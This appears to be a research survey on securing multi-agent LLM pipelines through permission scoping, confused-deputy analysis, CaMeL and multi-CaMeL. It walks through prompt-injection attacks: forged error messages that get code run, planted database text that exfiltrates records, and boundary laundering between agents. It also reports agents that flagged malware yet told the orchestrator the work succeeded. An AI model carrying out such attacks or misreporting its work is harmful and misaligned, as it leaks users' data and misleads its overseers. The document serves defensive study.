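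Mellafe Zuvic also measured how often models attempt forbidden calls, in a separate test of 27 models. The injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the call 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9% of the time. These rates count attempts in a sandbox, not actual losses. Models within each group varied widely: the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro preview never attempted the call, while two of the cheaper models always did.

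The attack's phrasing also made a large difference. GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action 28.3% of the time when the injected text demanded it crudely, and every time when the text made it seem part of the job. A company running a large pipeline has a financial reason to choose cheaper models, so it may especially need a check that doesn't depend on the model. But even flagship models attempted the forbidden action nearly one time in five on average.

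### What a policy can and cannot judge

ScopeGate works only if the model cannot influence the policy. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes from the policy any information that comes from a model's output, even indirectly or before the agent starts work. If an agent could read a supplier's new account number in an email and add it to the approved list, the same email could corrupt both the call and the list.

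This rule is demanding because somebody has to maintain the approved values from other records. *ToolFence* (2026) is less strict and has a separate model write the policy for each task. That model is given only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious email cannot reach it. Its policy can fix the recipient of a payment or require the value to come from a particular tool's result. But the model may misunderstand the request, and no program can make up for a bad policy. *Agenra* (2026) points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy.

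Limits on totals are easy to omit. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call, and its published algorithm doesn't add up amounts across calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found that limits on combined actions were one of the main unsolved problems.

Free text is harder to control than money. In the three-agent pipeline, a policy can confirm that Julie is an approved recipient, but not that the message to her is accurate or leaves out confidential information. Nobody can list every acceptable email. Software can search the message for protected text, as the monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) does, but that monitor can miss the same information if the model paraphrases it.

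Another option is to keep confidential information away from the model. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a proxy that checks calls and removes protected records and fields from the results before the agent sees them. They ran 3,621 trials with mock versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action took place. In their main comparison, the proxy reduced the failure rate from 57.6 to 0.2 percent.

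With the protection in place, agents fulfilled 60.9 percent of requests instead of 79.1 percent. But some of the requests they no longer fulfilled had involved protected data, and the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by about 22 percentage points. The researchers used a simplified version of their own company's product for the test. The protection applies only to tools, so it does not control what agents write in their final answers or in messages to one another. In four trials, the agent worked out an exact protected value it had never seen and included it in its answer.

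Premise 2 is therefore much easier to satisfy for some tools than for others. A company can list the accounts that may receive money and cap the total. For an agent that writes emails or summaries, the company may be able to limit who receives them and what information the agent can use, but a false or damaging message can still pass every check.

### Permissions for a single task

Even a well-designed role usually allows more than any one task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write, but a role that covers both tasks would still give it that permission.

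*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured the effect of limiting agents' permissions in a made-up company with six departments. A small language model read the description of each task and predicted which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had a score of 31. Limiting permissions by department reduced the score by 27.9 percent on average. Limiting them by both department and task reduced it by 84.4 percent.

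The limits also removed some permissions that the agents needed. With both limits in place, 23 percent of tasks lost at least one necessary permission and would have failed or required someone to step in. Noyan had set a target of fewer than 10 percent in advance, and no version of the classifier met it.

Better predictions would not remove all the unnecessary risk. A single permission, `database_read`, accounted for 34 percent of the unnecessary risk that remained after using the classifier, because it covers both harmless and confidential data. An attacker who can influence the task description may also get the classifier to grant too much access. This could be a particular problem in a pipeline, where the orchestrator may paste outside text into another agent's instructions.

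MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, calculates the permissions from the agent's plan instead of predicting them from the task. It uses the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define, each of which covers a known set of operations. One operation often falls under several permissions. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 out of 37. MiniScope therefore looks for the cheapest combination that covers the whole plan:

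*minimize* Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*)

Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if MiniScope selects permission *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and every operation in the plan must fall under at least one selected permission. Each permission's weight is the number of operations it allows. This is a rough measure of danger, since a permission that allows one destructive operation has a lower weight than one that allows ten harmless operations. Developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues also don't discuss whether there is only one best combination of permissions.

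If the plan requires a new permission, MiniScope asks the user to allow it once, for the current session, or permanently. A separate checker compares every call with the permissions granted so far, and the agent never holds the user's real credentials.

Suppose an agent has permission to read email, and one email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user for permission to send and delete messages, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. MiniScope cannot detect the problem itself, because it finds the fewest permissions needed for whatever the agent plans to do, even if an attacker has influenced the plan.

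MiniScope's calculations add only 1 to 6 percent to the running time, but its permission prompts are a bigger burden. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions for 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Those who always chose the permanent option soon had no more prompts to answer, but by then the agent had permanent access to everything it had needed. So MiniScope reduces the number of approvals but still requires someone to give them. A company that wanted to run it unattended would have to decide in advance which permissions to grant, which would be something like assigning the agent a role.

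Permissions that expire can be useful even when no person is present. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically, and Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Checking every call doesn't solve this problem, because each call may be authorized under a permission the agent should no longer have. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore treats expiry and per-call checks as different properties.

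Expiry does little against an attack during the task. If the task involves sending a message, the agent has permission to send while it may be reading malicious text. MiniScope does not prevent an agent from using a permitted tool with different arguments, so an attacker could still change the recipient. A check like ScopeGate's could catch that change, so the two approaches are more useful together than alone. Zhu and colleagues tested only single agents and left open how their permissions should work when the request comes from another agent.

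## The confused deputy: one agent using another's permissions

A tool call can pass checks on its tool, arguments and expiry date and still serve someone who has no right to the result. Under Premise 3, this cannot happen between agents, because no agent can get another to use its tools for a purpose the user did not authorize. Programmers encountered the same problem in the 1970s, in software without AI.

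### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file where it should write debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

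Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The customer presumably could not have written to that file directly, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some customers might have legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using.

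Stricter least privilege would have helped only partly. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file. The compiler could not do its job without permission to write there.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose whose authority to use for each request. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the command did not cover permissions for anything but files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

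This works because the compiler's code always uses the customer's capability for the notes and the company's for the statistics. A language model that held both capabilities would choose between them based on the text it had read, some of which might come from an attacker.

### A formal definition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem for AI agents. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy if

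`(s_user, s_target) ∉ R` and `(s_agent, s_target) ∈ R`.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- `s_user` is the user who started the task. The system has confirmed this user's identity, which Siu and colleagues write as `s_user ∈ S_auth,t`, where `S_auth,t` is the set of authenticated sources at time *t*.
- `s_agent` is the agent, and `s_target` is the resource it accesses.
- `R` is the set of permissions. A pair is in `R` (∈) if its first member may access its second, and is not in `R` (∉) otherwise.

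In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, it has acted as a confused deputy. Checking the employee's identity would not prevent this, since the employee has logged in properly.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds an explicit requirement that the deputy act because of the request. Without it, an agent that read the salary file for a routine backup just after the employee asked would also count as a confused deputy.

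Siu and colleagues consider only requests from the logged-in user. In a pipeline, requests also come from other agents, which may be passing on text from a web page or an email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses "confused deputy" for cases where an agent that lacks a permission gets a second agent to act for it, and the second agent wrongly takes the request as legitimate.

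The word "wrongly" is essential to the definition. If a designer put the requesting agent in place of `s_user`, all normal work in the three-agent pipeline would meet the formal condition, because the orchestrator has no access to the database and the database agent does. The definition therefore has to refer to the party whose request the work ultimately serves.

Other failures can have similar effects but need different remedies:

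| Problem | Example in the applicant pipeline | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Someone copies the database password and uses it from another computer | Make the credential work only for the database agent |
| Too many tools | The notification agent has `query_sql`, which it never needs | Remove the tool |
| Misuse on the agent's own account | The database agent deletes old records without being asked | Remove its permission to delete |
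| Confused deputy | Text in one applicant's CV gets the database agent to fetch the other applicants' records | Check whose request the query serves |

### How role limits create deputies

A single agent that has every tool can be a confused deputy for its user, but it does not need to ask another agent for help. Role limits create that need, because an agent that cannot finish a task with its own tools has a reason to ask one that can.

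The security company AppOmni found an example in Now Assist, a set of agents from the business software company ServiceNow. One agent could read and categorize support tickets, and another could read, create and change records. By default, agents published in the same place could find and call each other.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. The user opened a ticket containing instructions to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own, with the help of other agents if necessary. When an administrator had the ticket agent process it, the agents copied the confidential text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

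The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the user who had written the instructions. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behavior and clarified its documentation. Costello called the finding alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring such agents, recommends dividing them into small teams so that agents reading outside text cannot call powerful ones. It also recommends that a person approve outgoing emails and changes to records.

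In August 2026, Pillar Security described a failure in the code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. Some of the repository's agents could write to issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), and only highly privileged users could command them. Another agent sorted incoming pull requests. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) reports that the researchers showed attackers could manipulate the agents to gain privileges, reach sensitive credentials and tamper with pull requests. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws. Restricting which people may command an agent gives little protection if other agents can command it on a stranger's behalf.

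### Attacks on the choice of the next agent

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov measured how often an attacker could get a pipeline to run a harmful program by misleading it about which step should come next (*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, 2025). Their attack begins when a user asks the system to open a file or web page. The attacker has put a false error message in it, claiming that the content is available only if the system runs a file as a program. The reading agent, which needs no permission to run code, reports this error. The orchestrator, still trying to complete the user's task, then asks the code agent to run the file.

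They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. (CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models.) For each combination of model and orchestrator, they paired two versions of the user's request with three false error messages and ran each pairing ten times, for 60 trials per combination. An attack succeeded if the system tried to run a program that would give the attacker control of the user's computer. The table shows the results for their main attack, in which a web page leads the system to download the program.

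| System | Average reported | Range across models | Ordinary prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 33–88% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | 38–98% | no figure |
| AutoGen, fixed order of agents | 58% | 60–100% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 43–62% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 2–90% | 0% |

Some of the reported averages must be wrong or use an unexplained weighting. The average for the fixed order is lower than the result for any single model. Simple averages of the models' results range from about 48 to 77 percent. Either way, the attack often worked, and fixing the order of the agents did not prevent it because the code agent still ran.

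The comparison with ordinary prompt injection is less informative than it looks. Triedman and colleagues used three attack texts from earlier research that nobody had adapted to these systems. A false error message that leads a model to run a program is also a prompt injection in the broad sense, so the experiment mainly shows that a plausible error message worked much better than the older texts.

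Refusals by individual models gave little protection. GPT-4o never carried out a direct request to run such a program, but systems built on it ran one in 58 to 90 percent of the trials in the table. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run.

These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models instructions that would install malware. Seventeen complied when the instructions came in the user's prompt, 15 when they came from a retrieved document, and all 18 when they came from another agent.

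Newer models resist plain injected instructions far better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks per model on multi-agent systems without special protection. The attacks succeeded in 1.5 percent of tasks with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5, though the researchers caution that attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might succeed.

False information that contains no instruction is harder to resist. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with questions about 180 fictional facts. The answers were in a file store where the researchers had also planted forged records. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

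When Claude Code's orchestrator, Opus 5, read the files itself, it accepted one set of forgeries in 1 of 180 runs. When it had to delegate the reading to a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, it accepted them in 75. For Codex, with a different forgery, the number rose from 0 to 44. With a subagent as strong as the orchestrator, the numbers were 0 and 1, so delegation alone did not cause the errors. Both products resisted explicit injected instructions.

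The result has limits. When forgeries lacked the warning signs, both orchestrators accepted them almost every time, even when reading them directly, so delegation mattered only for forgeries that a careful reader would catch. The attack also failed in a code repository, where claims are easy to check. The harm was a wrong answer rather than an unauthorized action.

Still, the experiment shows a drawback of role limits. Wang and Mannby made Claude Code delegate by taking away the orchestrator's file tools, much as the orchestrator in the three-agent pipeline has no outside tools. Opus 5 pointed out the forgery's missing origin in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. An orchestrator that cannot open the original has to base its next step on a report that may omit the reason for doubt.

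### Whose permissions a request should carry

The standard remedy for a confused deputy is to let it use only the permissions that the requester also has:

*allowed* = *requester's permissions* ∩ *agent's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means "what both have in common". Allowing only these shared permissions solves the salary example, because the employee has no access to the personnel database. It also solves Hardy's example, provided the compiler writes its own statistics under its own authority.

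In the three-agent pipeline, the same rule would block all work if it treated the orchestrator as the requester. The orchestrator has no outside tools, so the database agent would be allowed

∅ ∩ {`query_sql`} = ∅,

or nothing. The notification agent could not send anything either. The designer could give the orchestrator access to the database and to email so that it had something to pass on, but that would recreate the all-powerful agent that role limits are supposed to avoid.

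An agent's permissions therefore have to come from the user it is working for. The database agent may read applicants' records for a recruiter who is allowed to read them, but not for an applicant using the same pipeline. The orchestrator passes on the user's permissions without needing a tool that can read the records itself.

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested an almost identical pipeline with this protection in place. The database agent could see a private table of employees' social security numbers only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker lacked this privilege but could add text to a public table. When a privileged user asked something harmless, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent read the attacker's text, fetched the social security numbers and returned them with an instruction to email them out. The orchestrator passed this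 instruction to the notification agent.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models from 2025, and counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in every 4 to 9 queries, o4-mini leaked it once in 3,000 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the data leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries, because the weaker model's paraphrase hid the attacker's intent.

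Every step in this attack was within the privileged user's permissions, as in the ServiceNow case. The user could read the numbers and could send email. The rule also has to take account of what the user asked for:

*allowed* = *user's permissions* ∩ *what the task needs* ∩ *agent's permissions*

Finding Mark's department requires one field of one public record and no email, so this rule would have stopped the attack at the first private query. For the recruiter's request, the rule would let the database agent read the applicants' table and the notification agent send one Slack message to Julie.

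Surapani and colleagues describe how a task's limits can be lost when one agent passes work to another. A user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for payment, and the orchestrator passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the calling agent but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues recommend an "authorization envelope", a record that travels with the task and specifies the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time and further delegation.

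### What standards and products provide

Existing standards already provide many parts of such a record. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software access to an account, expresses permissions as scopes such as `files.read`. Such a scope does not specify the task, the particular files or who may receive their contents. Two extensions add some of this information. Rich Authorization Requests describe a specific transaction, and token exchange issues a new token that records whom a service is acting for. Another kind of token, the macaroon, lets its holder add restrictions but not remove them, so an orchestrator could give the database agent one restricted to the applicants' table.

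Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared nine standards and found that none met all eight of their requirements for delegation between agents. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, got new authorization rules in July 2026. Under these rules, a token works only for the server it was issued for. But the rules do not record the chain of delegation or narrow permissions each time one agent delegates to another.

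Products leave similar gaps. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a hijacked model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limits what an agent can do with delegated authority. None is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add these limits themselves. Agent services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which tools or services an agent reaches. However, Surapani and colleagues found that the service receiving a call can identify the agent but not what the user delegated or for which task.

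Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. It starts with a token that covers the permissions the user has granted. At each delegation, it issues a new, short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use and that grants no more than the previous one. It checks the token again on every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when all agents shared one broad credential.

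The comparison is weak evidence about real pipelines, because the simulation supplied the exact limits of each subtask and the broker enforced them. The researchers' company, VotalAI, also sells a product based on the same principles. The broker's guarantee that delegation cannot expand the permissions the user granted is still useful, but it doesn't ensure that agents use those permissions for the user's purpose. *DelegateGuard* (2026) addresses this by tying permissions to a purpose and having a monitor outside the model check every operation that moves data or creates another delegate.

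How well either approach works depends on how narrow the user's first grant is, particularly because the orchestrator that divides it up may already have read an attacker's text. If the recruiter grants permission to read applicants' records and send messages, a hijacked orchestrator can have all the records emailed to a stranger without exceeding the grant. If the grant covers only three fields of the applicants' table and one Slack message to Julie, the orchestrator can't do this. But the recruiter only typed a sentence asking for a summary, and according to Surapani and colleagues, turning such a sentence into limits that software can enforce is an unsolved problem.

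## Why protecting each agent separately does not protect the pipeline

Because it is so hard to turn a request into exact permissions, some researchers have instead approached premise 3 by trying to ensure that text from outside can never determine which tools an agent calls. This works well for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found in tests that it no longer works when one protected agent passes work to another, unless the designer also changes how the agents communicate.

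### How CaMeL protects a single agent

The approach began with *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never receives the untrusted text. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, ordinary software fetches the email and stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model instructs the quarantined model to summarize `$VAR1`, and the software stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then has the software show `$VAR2` to the user, without having read the email or the summary.

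Instructions in an email can therefore no longer direct the privileged model, which has the tools, but planted text can still do harm. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the notes from a meeting. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document to the attacker.

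CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a defense against this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that the privileged model (the planner, from here on) turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program, called the interpreter, records where each value came from (its provenance). Bob's address is recorded as coming from the notes, so it is marked as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow emails only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

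The fixed program gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted instructions determine which tool calls are possible and in what order. The policies protect the data passed to those calls, such as the recipient's address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies because the results would have depended on which of the many possible policies they chose. They asked whether control-flow integrity carries over from the agents to the pipeline. If it doesn't, CaMeL's full protection doesn't carry over either.

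### An attack on three protected agents

As in the earlier example, the user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. Each agent now has its own CaMeL protection, with GPT-5.2 as both the planner and the quarantined model. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' information to an outside address, `ruth@email.com`.

1. The orchestrator's planner reads the user's request and writes a program. The program will get the applicants' information from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarize it, and put the summary into an instruction for the notification agent.
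2. The database agent's planner reads the orchestrator's request and writes a program that selects every row of the table. The program returns the rows, including the attacker's text, without showing them to the planner.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter stores the rows as untrusted data, and the quarantined model summarizes them. The orchestrator's planner doesn't see them either.
4. The orchestrator's program adds the summary to the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and sends the result to the notification agent. The attacker's request is still in it.
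5. The notification agent's planner reads all of this as an instruction from its user. It writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the summary to `ruth@email.com`. The interpreter runs both calls.

The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. The notification agent also worked as designed, since its program followed from its instructions, but part of those instructions came from the database. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, where one agent handles text as untrusted data and the next receives it as a trusted instruction.

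A policy that checks where a recipient's address came from would probably have allowed the email. The notification agent's planner wrote the attacker's address into its program, so the interpreter would have treated it as coming from the user. A fixed list of approved recipients, like the list of accounts in ScopeGate, would have blocked the email.

The malicious request also survived being summarized by a model before the database's contents reached the notification agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this kind of rephrasing between agents to stop injected text from spreading.

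Protecting each agent separately does stop attacks that need to hijack the agent that first reads the attacker's text. In the OMNI-LEAK pipeline, text in a public table had led the database agent to query a private table. When Peters-Gill and colleagues added CaMeL to the pipeline's agents, the attack failed in all five trials because the database agent's planner never saw the attacker's text.

### The theorem and its proof

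A single successful attack might reflect a careless program by one orchestrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore proved a general result for pipelines arranged as a tree, in which every agent except the one at the top takes instructions from exactly one parent:

*If a pipeline has more than one agent, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then the pipeline does not have control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it does.*

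The proof assumes that the agents can carry out two kinds of request. Calling a child agent counts here as using a tool.

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request leads the agent to call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request leads the agent to call the first tool with any chosen arguments and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first one's result. The two may be the same tool.

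The tree contains at least one other agent, so the agent with the untrusted tool (for example, a tool that reads web pages) must have a child or a parent.

If an agent has a child agent, at least one request leads it to read a page and give the child an instruction containing text from that page. The child's planner treats the instruction as trusted, so the child's plan now depends on the page.

If an agent has a parent, then some request leads the parent to have the agent read a page and return the text. The parent then calls the agent again with an instruction that includes that text. The agent's planner was shielded from the page during the first call, but in the second call the planner reads the page's text as an instruction.

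The attack on the applicant pipeline closely resembles the proof's case where the agent has a parent. The proof uses two calls to the same agent because the parent may have no other child. In the attack, the orchestrator had another child, the notification agent, and the second call went there.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes only that at least one request can break the pipeline's control-flow integrity. If the user asks the orchestrator to tell Julie that applications have closed, for example, nothing from the database needs to reach another agent, so the attacker has no way to influence the pipeline.

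An attack can still fail after control-flow integrity is lost. The proof ends once untrusted text has reached a planner as part of its instructions. At that point the pipeline has lost its guarantee, and whether the planner obeys the text depends on the model, as it would without CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call their assumption mild, which is fair for a general-purpose orchestrator. People want such a system to handle requests its designer didn't foresee, and "find this out and tell someone about it" is an ordinary request. The assumption is much less plausible for a pipeline that does one job every night using a program its designer fixed in advance. If that program never puts a tool's output into another agent's instructions, no request can make it do so, and the proof does not apply.

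A fixed pipeline may still need to act on what it reads. It can do this more safely if agents pass on only values too narrow to contain an instruction. Willison made an exception of this kind in 2023, allowing the privileged model to receive the quarantined model's answer if ordinary software has checked that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this exception into a general method. The agent that reads untrusted text can pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a preset list. In the paper's shopping agent, a quarantined model reads each product review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. A malicious review may order the agent not to buy the product, but two numbers cannot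 convey that order. In the paper's software-fixing agent, the quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers, and other agents work out a fix from the code.

It is less clear how narrow a value must be if it contains text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a suggestion that a coding agent could safely see function names from untrusted documentation if each name had at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this because an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits the limit and refers to a command that deletes files.

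Narrow values can also be false. A dishonest reviewer can write a glowing review that scores 10, and Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of misleading information from the attacks they aim to prevent. An attacker who controls the value can still influence what the next agent does. However, if the value must be one of five categories, the designer can check in advance what the pipeline would do with each one, which nobody can do for every possible paragraph of text.

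In the applicant pipeline, the database agent could return each person's years of experience as a number and their profession as a choice from a list. It could not return their names this way, and a summary without names would be of little use to Julie.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, lets agents pass on names and other free text without showing it to the next planner. Each call to another agent has a message, which the receiving planner reads as its instructions, and a separate set of variables, whose contents the planner cannot see. The orchestrator's call to the notification agent might look like this:

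```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to the recipient on Slack.",
    variables={"recipient": "Julie", "summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planner writes a program that fetches the two variables and passes them to `send_slack_message`. If the summary contains the attacker's request, Julie receives an odd message, but no email goes to Ruth.

The orchestrator's prompt tells it to put anything that came from a tool into the variables. The interpreter enforces this by not allowing any part of the message to depend on a tool's output. It also tracks each variable's provenance as the variable moves to the next agent, so a policy there can take it into account.

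Under these rules, every planner reads only trusted text, so each agent's program depends only on trusted instructions. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's program gives a single program that describes the whole pipeline. The pipeline as a whole therefore has control-flow integrity.

This argument holds only if the interpreter tracks provenance correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found several errors in the original CaMeL interpreter, which multi-CaMeL extends. One concerns assignments the program skips. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and then changes it to "no" unless a web page contains a certain word. If the word is there, the program skips the change, and the interpreter may still treat the variable as trusted even though its value depends on the page. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has this weakness.

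Garby and colleagues also report that CaMeL's interpreter treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer text. This could be more serious for a pipeline, because the orchestrator in the applicant example built the dangerous instruction this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to two other criticisms by Garby and colleagues but do not discuss this one. Their interpreter did stop the attacks they tested, so it may handle the common cases correctly.

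The guarantee also covers only pipelines arranged as a tree, not agents that share a memory or can all call one another, as ServiceNow's agents could by default. An agent that remembers earlier calls would need further protection, because its memory might contain untrusted text that its planner could later treat as an instruction.

### MultiAgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

To measure how well the protections work, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for pipelines. The original benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, set in an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. In the new version, called MultiAgentDojo, an orchestrator delegates each task to two to four specialized agents. The office tools, for example, are divided among an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent.

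Combining each task with the attack goals for its setting gives 949 attacked tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of them on five models, testing each model without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL. The table shows the attack success rate, which here is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
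|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately prevented nearly all the attacks. Based on the percentages, about nine of 4,745 succeeded, and all of these involved boundary laundering. A designer might reasonably ask whether such a rare failure is worth fixing.

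One reason to fix it is that the attack texts came from a test of single agents, so they were not written to get from one agent into another's instructions. The attack on the applicant pipeline did get through, using GPT-5.2, a newer model than either of the two that failed here. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a harder test, in which testers compromise one agent and see how far the effects spread.

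One of the successful attacks also began with an innocent request: the user asked the system to look at Dora's and Eve's websites and send them feedback. Each agent ran CaMeL separately, and the orchestrator's program pasted the text of Dora's site into its instruction to the Slack agent. The text included a request to send Alice a link, and the Slack agent sent it.

Multi-CaMeL resisted a different attack on the same task, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed, but the feedback the system sent was worthless. The orchestrator's planner could not read the websites, so it wrote the feedback in advance and praised Dora's "clean design". Apart from the attack, the text from Dora's site contained only an email address and a statement that it was Dora's personal website. The planner could have had the quarantined model read the site and write the feedback, but it didn't.

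The main test of how much protection hinders ordinary work was AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialized agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Removing 29 tasks that were impossible to complete as written left 112, none of which involved an attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
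| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |
| Mean | 79.5% | 57.9% | 54.7% |

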